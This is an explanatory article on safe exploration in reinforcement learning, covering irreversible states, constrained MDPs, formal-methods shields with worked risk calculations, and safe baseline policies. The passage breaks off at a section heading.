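# Restricting exploration in reinforcement learning with prior knowledge and nearby sensing

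## Why restrict exploration, and what can it be restricted with?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody shows the agent the right actions, so it has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it does not yet know in order to learn from them. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but a robot that tries the wrong thing can break itself or injure someone, and later success cannot undo that harm. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to let the agent learn while keeping it from such harmful actions.

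In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. They wrote that an exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and that outside toy environments those consequences can destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

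### A grid with a pit

A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid five squares wide and three high. A charging station stands in the bottom right corner, and a pit fills the three squares between the two corners. Each square is a state, and in every state the robot has four actions: up, down, left and right. It earns 10 points for reaching the charger and loses 1 point for each move. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot, or agent, looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later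 rewards count for less.

The pit is a fatal state, meaning one that the robot must never enter, whatever reward might follow. Each entry is one safety violation.

At the start the robot knows none of this. A common way for it to learn is epsilon-greedy exploration. Most of the time the robot takes the action with the highest estimated return, but with a small probability, say 10%, it picks one of the four actions at random. Beside the pit one action in four is fatal, so the chance of a random fall is 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%, at each step. Over 20 such steps the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975²⁰, about 40%. The shortest route to the charger has four steps beside the pit, so even a robot that has already learned that route has about a 40% chance of falling within five trips.

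Reducing the share of random actions from 10% to 1% mostly just delays a fall. The risk per step drops to 0.25%, but over 1,000 steps beside the pit the chance of a fall is still about 92%, the same as over 100 steps at 10%. The robot also learns more slowly, because the random actions were its source of new information. A heavy penalty for falling doesn't help much either. Random actions are chosen without regard to the estimated returns, so the robot can step into a pit that it already rates at minus one million.

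Less random methods can be worse. The R-max algorithm treats any action the agent has not tried often enough as if it earned the largest possible reward. On the grid, this steers the robot into the pit, because "down" at the edge is an untried action like any other. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max is designed to avoid danger, and that consistently following one bad plan for a long time may do more harm than scattered random moves.

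### Why the standard theory assumes that mistakes can be undone

Much of the mathematical theory of exploration concerns regret: the reward that an optimal policy would have collected, minus the reward that the learner actually collected while learning. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner (2008), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved one of the standard results. They described an environment by its diameter, D. To obtain it, take every pair of states, find the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and keep the largest of those averages. With S states, A actions and T steps, the regret of their algorithm is, with high probability, at most of the order of

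$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent goes on. The diameter enters the formula because a bad exploratory move may carry the learner into a poor region, from which it needs about D steps to return.

It never returns from the pit, so the number of steps from the pit to the charger is infinite. The diameter D is then infinite too, and the formula no longer limits anything. Auer and colleagues said that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds of this kind. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is blunter about the usual restriction to forgiving environments, saying that much of the field "assumes away the problem".

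This assumption is called ergodicity, though authors define it differently. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) called an environment ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some policy, which for a finite environment means that its diameter is finite. Others reserve the word for a stricter condition that every policy must meet. Moldovan and Abbeel complained that researchers presented ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. They gave the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash.

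Even a cleverer algorithm could not do without the assumption unless it had some other help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrated this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no information about which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it may miss heaven, but if it tries the action, it may land in hell. More computation cannot help, because the agent lacks the information it needs to choose. They grouped existing solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask someone for help.

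The assumption that the agent can recover is easy to miss. Simulators build it in when they reset the robot to its starting square after every fall, since the pit then delays the robot only a little and the diameter is finite again. The definition of regret can also build it in. Some analyses compare the agent with a good policy only on the states that the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues observed that an agent that has entered hell counts as a success by that measure, since every action available there is equally good.

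Permanent loss also makes average reward per trial a misleading way to judge a policy. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. If we add up the expected rewards trip by trip, the safe route catches up at about the 23rd trip and stays ahead from then on. A robot that always goes through the crowd has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. The problem arises even if the robot knows the odds, because an objective that scores each trip separately leaves out the future deliveries lost when the robot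 is destroyed.

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only policies under which the agent, if recalled, could still return home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, so they used a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently and accepted some lost exploration. They also showed that a list of safe states and actions may not be enough. In one of their small examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what follows.

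Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rejected the return-home idea as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot whose job is to glue a part into place must do something it cannot undo. The objection seems right for a general definition, but the rule is still sensible for a helicopter or a rover, where nearly every irreversible outcome is a wreck.

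### Safety while learning, and safety afterwards

An agent can wreck several robots while learning a policy that is safe to deploy. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning to maximise return while respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which allows the constraints to apply in either phase or both. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which they apply during both training and deployment.

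Whether an agent must be safe during training or only afterwards depends on where it trains. In a simulator, falls do no physical damage, so only the finished policy has to be safe. On a physical machine, the first fall may wreck the machine. An account accompanying OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training because it has not yet learned what to do, while people work within its reach. The factory can put up a barrier or switch the arm off when somebody approaches, but a car learning in traffic cannot be kept away from people in these ways.

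Studies have not always measured safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. If two training runs produced the same policy, one after 3 falls and the other after 3,000, they would be rated equal if only the final policies were compared. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the final policy's task performance, its compliance with the safety limits, and the average cost per step over all of training. Five years later, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) still described many benchmark studies as comparing algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy alone. Readers of such a study cannot infer from a low violation rate how many violations the agent committed during training.

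### Limits on expected cost

The usual way to write a safety requirement into the model is the constrained Markov decision process, which the field credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Next to the reward, the environment now issues one or more costs. On the grid a single cost will do: 1 for entering the pit, 0 for everything else. The designer sets a limit for each cost, and the agent has to solve

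$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where π is a policy, J_r its expected return, J_{c_i} its expected total or average for the i-th cost, and d_i the limit.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward can discourage unsafe behavior, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's account uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose reckless driving earns 1 extra point per trip and carries a 1% chance of a collision. A fine of 50 points then reduces the reward by only half a point per trip on average, so the agent still gains by driving recklessly. The fine has to exceed 100 points, but the designer can work that out only by knowing the collision risk in advance. If the fine is too large, the agent may fail to learn the task at all. With a constraint, the designer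 instead picks the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

The algorithm can make that adjustment only after the car has had collisions. Until then, the measured cost is zero, the limit appears to be satisfied, and the algorithm does not raise the fine. Methods that estimate danger directly also depend on failures. García and Fernández discussed a risk function that gives the probability of ending in an error state from each state. They noted that the agent can learn this function only by visiting error states repeatedly, including "helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies". Gathering evidence of safety is slow too, since it takes about 300 trips without a collision to say with 95% confidence that the risk per trip is below 1%.

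A second gap is that the constraint applies to an expectation, so a policy that destroys one robot in every hundred trips satisfies a limit of 0.01 per trip. Some stricter versions of the model cap the probability of a large total cost, or the expected cost in each state. On the grid, setting the limit to zero leaves only policies that never fall, but the agent cannot tell which policies those are when it starts learning. Ray and colleagues, who argued for making constraints the standard formalism, conceded that the model defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a way to explore acceptably. A later section discusses how far an agent can get by learning from harm.

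### Where the restriction can come from

García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the objective, which is what the agent tries to maximise, and methods that change only exploration, which is the actions the agent tries while it learns. The table applies their main categories to the grid and leaves out a group of objectives borrowed from finance.

| Branch | Approach | On the grid |
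|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | Worst-case criterion | Rank policies by their worst outcome instead of their average |
| Changed objective | Risk-sensitive criterion | Subtract a penalty for variable returns or for the probability of a fall |
| Changed objective | Constrained criterion | Maximise return while expected falls stay under a limit |
| Changed exploration | Initial knowledge | Start with estimates that already rate the pit as bad |
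| Changed exploration | Demonstrations | Derive a policy from recorded safe trips |
| Changed exploration | Teacher advice | Let the robot ask for help, or let a teacher step in, at the edge |
| Changed exploration | Risk-directed exploration | Use a measure of risk to decide how often to try each action |

The border between changing the objective and restricting exploration is not sharp. A new objective also alters what the agent tries, and García and Fernández acknowledged that the constrained criterion could belong to either branch. In practice, the two differ in timing. A changed objective steers the robot away from the pit once it has some estimate of the danger, whereas a restriction on exploration can work from the first step, provided the information behind it doesn't come from falling in. García and Fernández likewise concluded that, in a high-risk environment, an agent cannot avoid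 every bad state without some knowledge from outside its own trials, because when it explores at random, it has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

Such knowledge can be very modest. Amodei and colleagues asked whether a person who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and remarked that deciding takes "only a tiny bit of prior knowledge". It is enough to know that being near a tiger is dangerous and reading is not. From here on, prior knowledge means anything about the task, its physics or its dangers that the agent receives before it explores. On the grid, a map of the three pit squares and the rule "never step onto one" would be enough. The robot can take four actions in each of 11 squares, which makes 44 combinations. The rule removes 4 of them, leaves 40 open to exploration, and reduces the 2.5% risk to zero. A shield, a component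 that checks each action before the robot carries it out, can enforce the rule.

All this holds only if the prior knowledge is correct. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a helicopter hard-coded to gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. They thought such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that anyone could list all the ways an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail. García and Fernández warned that even an agent that starts with good estimates will reach states those estimates don't cover as it explores further.

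Suppose nobody has a map, but the robot has a sensor that detects missing floor one square ahead. It can rule out the same four moves, each when it reaches the edge. This is proximal sensing, which reveals danger only within a limited distance. García and Fernández's 2015 taxonomy has no category for it. Proximal sensing belongs with changed exploration and is closest to risk-directed exploration, because both use information gathered along the way to change the next choice without changing the objective. But the risk-directed methods in the taxonomy calculate risk from the agent's own learning, for instance from errors in its predictions of reward, whereas a floor sensor detects danger before the robot is harmed.

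Even so, the sensor depends on prior knowledge. Somebody has to tell the robot that "no floor" means danger, or it will learn this by falling. The helicopter's rule likewise combines a measured height with an engineer's decision about which heights are too low. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines sensing and prior knowledge in a more general algorithm, SafeMDP. The agent starts from states and actions that it knows to be safe, and assumes that safety changes in a regular way from one state to its neighbours. It moves to an unvisited state only once its observations nearby imply that the state is safe and will not leave it stuck. A pit with sheer sides in a level floor would fit the assumption of regular change poorly, because the square next to the pit is as flat as any other.

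## How do rules and a model supplied in advance rule out dangerous actions?

On the grid with the pit, the four moves to forbid were easy to find because every move had its intended effect and the danger was always one step away. But a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and a robot on ice doesn't always go where it steers. In such cases, a designer needs a procedure that takes a safety rule and a model of what actions do, and returns the actions the agent may take in each state.

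Such procedures come from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and most later work on shields builds on their construction.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to do this using the least heating energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

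The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, most of the tank's rule reads

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{level}>0)\,\wedge\,\mathsf{G}(\text{level}<100)\,\wedge\,\mathsf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathsf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

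The last part of the formula means that if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two steps after that. A matching part for opening is omitted here. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.

The second input is a model of the dynamics that matter for safety. In the model of the tank, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn for itself.

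The algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game between two players. At each step the environment player picks any water level that the model permits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The algorithm starts with the set of states in which the rule is already broken. It adds every state from which the environment player can force the game into that set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining states are the winning region, where the controller can keep the rule forever. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in that region whatever the environment player does.

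For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the finished shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from how the valve works and is not written into the rule. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add up to 6 litres. Opening it at 93 litres can therefore raise the level to 99 at most, while opening it at 94 can raise it to 100. The lower limit of 4 litres arises in the same way, since closing the valve for three seconds can lower the level by 3 litres.

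This backward search also finds lead-to-fatal states, which are not yet fatal but from which every possible course ends in a fatal state. A car too close to the cliff to stop is in such a state. The game excludes more than these, because it is solved for the worst behaviour that the model permits. For example, it rules out opening the valve at 94 litres, although this would do no harm if somebody were running a bath. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Building the shield took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a 9-by-9 grid.

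### Blocking before the choice or correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In masking, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In replacement, the agent chooses freely, and the shield either passes the action on or substitutes another. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

When the shield replaces an action, the agent can score its original choice in two ways. Suppose the robot at the edge of the pit chooses "down", the shield substitutes "right", and the robot earns a reward. The agent can record a penalty for "down", or it can credit "down" with the reward that "right" earned. If it credits "down", it will learn to rate "down" as a good action on that square, which is accurate as long as the shield is running. Penalties discourage the unsafe choice, but they do not guarantee that the final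 policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore required the shield to stay active after training in both cases. If the shield were removed, a robot that had trained safely could still take dangerous actions.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions at every step. Replacement works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns. The designer also has to choose the substitute action, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest.

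The 2017 experiments included a 15-by-9 grid with another agent circling the middle. Some learners submitted one action at a time, and others submitted a ranked list of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only the learner that submitted three actions and received no penalty for the shield's corrections found the best route. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score about the same. The shields for the grids were built from exact models of those grids, so these tests provide little evidence about shields built from rougher models.

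### Putting a number on the danger

The game treats all possible outcomes alike, however improbable. On a slippery floor, a slide into the pit is possible from many squares, so a shield that insists on certainty may block most useful moves or find that no policy is acceptable. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a probability. The model becomes a Markov decision process, and a program called a model checker calculates the risk of each action in each state:

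$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;V_{h-1}(s').$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. V is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within the remaining h − 1 steps. The calculation starts with no steps left, when V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and works backwards. For each step added, up to the chosen horizon h, V in a safe state is the risk of its least risky action. The risk of an action is therefore calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards.

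Suppose one row of tiles separates an agent from a stream of lava. The agent can step right, over ice, or step back onto firm ground. On ice, it has a 0.1 probability of sliding one row towards the lava instead of making its intended move. The row beside the lava is all ice, so if the agent slides once, even its safest next move has a 0.1 chance of taking it into the lava. The risk of entering the lava within two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the agent steps right and zero if it steps back.

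The designer sets a risk tolerance, the highest estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may accept. With a tolerance of 0.01, the shield allows the step to the right. With a tolerance of 0.001, it blocks that step and allows only the way back. If there were a second row of ice before the lava, the agent would have to slide three times in a row to reach it, so the three-step risk would be 0.001 and the step would pass the stricter test. A lower tolerance therefore keeps the agent farther from the lava.

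Sometimes no action is within the tolerance, for instance after the agent has already slid to the lava's edge. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the least risky actions. Jansen and colleagues used a relative test from the start. It multiplies an action's risk by a factor δ between 0 and 1 and allows the action if the result is no higher than the lowest risk available in that state. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The test suits an agent that is already in trouble because it always allows at least one action. However, if the safest action has a 40% risk, the same δ allows actions with an 80% risk. Where a risk-free action exists, the test blocks every action that carries any risk. In the lava example, it would forbid the step to the right at any δ above zero, even if the agent slid only once in a million steps.

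Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first learned how ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes and counting their moves for each rough position of the player, such as near or far, north or south. They ignored the dots, which don't affect safety, and this cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looked 10 steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned ghost model build up over more steps. The table gives the results over 300 training episodes. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each step and 500 for being caught.

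| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Scores rose in every maze. But a game ends only when the player clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so the last column also shows how often the shield failed. Ghosts still caught the player in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in every game in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explained that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. In a second task, a forklift in a simulated warehouse had to avoid other vehicles. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of completed runs from 16% to 71%.

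### The MiniGridSafe experiments

For years, building such a shield required skill in specialised modelling languages and a lot of custom code. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 software, TempestPy, connects shield construction to the programming tools that reinforcement learning researchers normally use. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents, which automatically generates the model for the shield from each world's definition.

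They trained agents in two of these worlds and averaged five runs for each condition. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, and the shielded agents used a version that accepts masks. In the first world, a slippery cliff, the agent had to reach a goal past lava. Tilted tiles made it slip north or south with probability 0.1. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They compared shields with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001 against no shield. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell a small number of times. The unshielded agent eventually reached a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

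In the second world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The agent lost 1 point when caught and 0.01 for each step. Here the tolerance was zero, and the shield allowed for any move open to the adversary, although the adversary really followed a fixed patrol. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. Pranger and Könighofer attributed the difference in reward to the shield handling avoidance, which let the agent focus on finding the goal.

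The comparison is clean but favours shields. The software generates each model from the world itself, so the model's slip probabilities and lava positions are exactly right. The worlds also have to be small, because TempestPy currently lists every state of the model individually. Pranger and Könighofer presented the results as learning curves, without a table of violation counts, so the difference between the two tolerances is hard to judge.

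### Many small risks

Small risks add up, so the probability of a violation over a whole run can exceed 0.01 even if every step passes the test with a tolerance of 0.01. The delivery robot's risks added up in this way as it kept driving through the crowd.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that even two decisions, each within a shield's risk limit, can together exceed it. In one of their examples, the agent can twice take a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster, then faces an unavoidable 10% chance. Each gamble, judged alone and assuming careful behaviour afterwards, has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a tolerance of 0.2 allows both. An agent that takes both meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Pranger and Könighofer describe their shields as provably enforcing the chosen limit, but for any tolerance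 above zero that can only be true of each action separately. With a tolerance of zero, as in their adversary experiment, the combined risk is also zero.

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that only observes the agent's choices as they happen cannot both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every acceptable policy alone, even if it keeps count of the risk taken so far. For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the overall limit on fatal outcomes is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. When the agent chooses the fatal door in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with the policy that takes the fatal door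 only in the left room, which is within the limit. If it allows the fatal door in both rooms, it also allows the policy that always kills the agent.

Heck and colleagues offer three compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about unexamined branches. It keeps the guarantee, but in their tests it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest action everywhere. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it loses the guarantee. A third version starts strict and updates itself between episodes, adding choices that the agent has tried to make as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It therefore blocks a risky but acceptable choice the first time the agent proposes it.

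### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far the model has contained exact probabilities, which designers seldom have. If the slip probability on the ice lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2, the two-step risk lies between 0.0025 and 0.04. A shield that has to be right for every probability in that range uses the highest risk, 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.01, it blocks the step even if the true risk is 0.01.

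Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method on this principle. Their model gives each transition a set of possible probabilities and assumes the worst ones. They prove that their shield is "sound and optimal" for such a model. Sound means that every policy the shield allows keeps the total probability of a violation within the limit, whichever probabilities in the sets apply. Optimal means that for every policy that stays within the limit in the worst case, the shield allows one with the same return, or nearly the same if the underlying risk calculation is approximate. The optimality proof also requires the simplified model to be detailed enough to identify which real course of events took place.

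This is consistent with the two-room result because the agent here has an extra task. It starts with a violation budget equal to the overall limit. With each action, it must declare how it will divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, so that the average, under the worst-case probabilities, stays within what remains. Before the coin toss, the agent would assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. These budgets then determine what the shield allows in each room. A shield that only watches could not obtain this information. The budget also stops small risks from adding up past the limit.

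The sets shrink as data come in. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action in each state many times and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability given a count of successes and trials. For the ice, if the true slip probability is 0.1 and the samples happen to match it exactly, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Samples | Slides seen | Interval for the slip probability | Worst-case two-step risk |
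|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 19.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 1.1% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the shield blocks the step to the right after 100 samples and allows it after 1,000. With a tolerance of 1%, it keeps blocking the step, because the true risk is exactly 1% and the upper end of the interval stays above that. A full model needs wider intervals than these, because the permitted 5% chance of error covers all the transitions together.

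Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*, drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. They compared it with a shield built from the true probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. With few samples, the robust shield was over-cautious and returns were low. In a slippery *Pac-Man* maze, the sets of plausible probabilities were too wide to build any shield that met the safety limit. As samples increased, returns approached those under the true model, and the robust shields that could be built met the limit throughout. The raw-frequency shield often earned higher returns but frequently broke the limit at small and medium sample sizes. Safety was measured on 15 test episodes and averaged over three random seeds, which is enough to reveal the raw-frequency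 shield's frequent failures but too few to detect a rare violation, so confidence in the robust shield rests mainly on the proof.

### Where do the samples come from?

In those experiments the samples came from a simulator that could be started in any state. A real robot would have to take dangerous actions many times to collect the same samples. On the grid with the pit, 20,000 samples for each of 44 combinations of square and action require 880,000 moves, including 80,000 steps into the pit. Recorded data from earlier operation can help, but it tends to contain few examples of dangerous actions, which are the ones the shield most needs data on. A simulator with the correct slip probabilities already contains the knowledge that the samples are meant to supply.

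In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect the data itself. The agent explores under a shield and counts the outcomes of its actions, and the system periodically recalculates the shield from those counts. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

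Learning can stall if the shield assumes the worst. If the slip probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, a shield that assumes 0.2 blocks the step onto the ice. The agent then never steps there, so the interval never narrows and the shield keeps blocking the step. Brorholt and colleagues therefore also consider an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of the range. It calculates a two-step risk of 0.25% and allows the step, so the agent learns how slippery the ice is. But if the true probability is 0.2, the agent has been taking a 4% risk under a 1% tolerance.

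Learning about a danger somewhere harmless would be safer. Jansen and colleagues did something similar when they studied ghosts in small mazes and used the resulting model in larger ones. A robot could likewise count its slides on ice far from any lava. The designer then has to assume that the ice, or the ghosts, will behave the same way in the dangerous place. Brorholt and colleagues avoid that assumption by estimating the effects of each action in each state separately, so their agent can learn about a tile only by trying actions there.

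### Dangers missing from the model

Suppose that the pit on the grid covers a fourth square, which the map shows as floor. The model checker assigns a step onto that square a risk of zero, which is within any tolerance, so even the strictest shield lets the robot walk in. No shield of this kind can block a danger that its model does not contain. Better statistics do not remove the problem. Where the designer fixes the list of possible transitions in advance, as Brorholt and colleagues do, the estimates cover only the transitions on that list.

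Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also test a version that has to discover the possible transitions from data. They point out that sampling alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. A floor that held in all of 1,000 trials might still give way once in 1,000. They therefore assume that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability, which determines how many trials the agent needs before it may rule out the transitions it hasn't seen. That minimum is prior knowledge, and it can be wrong. The method also needs a list of unsafe states, so collecting more samples won't keep a robot out of a chemical spill that nobody has labelled as dangerous.

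Alshiekh and colleagues built this limit into their game by declaring the controller the winner if the real environment does something the model rules out. From then on, the shield guarantees nothing. They called the need for an approximate model of unsafe actions the main drawback of their approach, and argued that it is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state. Researchers have since extended shields to agents that see only part of the state and to physics that changes over time, which later sections cover.

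Some mismatches between the model and the real system can be detected before they cause harm. If a tank gains 5 litres in one second but the model's maximum inflow is 2 litres per second, a system that checks for such contradictions could close the valve before the tank is full. But when the map is missing a pit square, the robot first observes the error when it falls in.

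## How does a known safe policy limit what the agent tries?

A designer without a usable model of the floor may still have a route that works. On the grid with the pit, the robot could go up two squares, along the top row and down to the charger. This route takes 8 moves and earns 2 points, while the shortest takes 6 moves and earns 4. If a technician has driven the robot along the top row hundreds of times without a fall, the route can serve as a prior policy, a way of acting that the designer already knows to be safe, though it isn't the best. It stays safe even if the map is missing a pit square in the middle row, because the evidence for its safety comes from past trips, not the map.

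Those trips provide no information about the middle row, where the shorter route is. To find it, the robot has to leave the familiar route, and it needs a rule for when to return control to the prior policy.

### Staying close to familiar states

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a rule based on distance. Its algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), starts from a working but mediocre controller, called the baseline, and has two stages.

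In the first stage, the agent learns to copy the baseline. It keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state and the action that the baseline took there. At every step, it measures the distance d from the current state s to each stored state sᵢ, treating positions, speeds and angles as coordinates. The risk of the current state is then

$$\rho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s,s_i)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

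A state with risk 0 counts as known, and the agent repeats the action stored with the nearest case. In a state with risk 1, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and action as a new case. García and Fernández set the threshold θ to the average distance that the baseline covers in one step. As the memory fills, the baseline acts less often. After 40 to 50 trials of a simulated parking task, the agent was handling nearly every step from memory and had not hit anything.

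Recording everything the baseline does is a simpler way to copy it, but this failed on a simulated helicopter. After 100 flights and 600,000 stored cases, the copy still crashed continually. Each copied action was slightly off, and the errors added up until the helicopter reached states far from any stored case. PI-SRL switches back to the baseline in those states, and it produced a copy that did not crash, using at most 49,735 stored cases.

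In the second stage, the agent looks for improvements by adding random noise to the stored actions in known states. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so a small σ mostly produces small changes. If the agent reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known state. After each trial, the agent updates its memory only if the total reward came within 5% of the best trial so far. It replaces a stored action when the noisy version did better than expected, and it adds the baseline's actions from the unknown states it passed through.

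The known region therefore moves as the agent learns. In the parking task, the baseline drove the long way round an obstacle. The agent first shortened this path by passing closer to the obstacle, then found a shorter one on the other side. By trial 200 the old path was no longer in its memory, because the algorithm deletes the least-used cases when the memory is full.

### Failures at different noise levels

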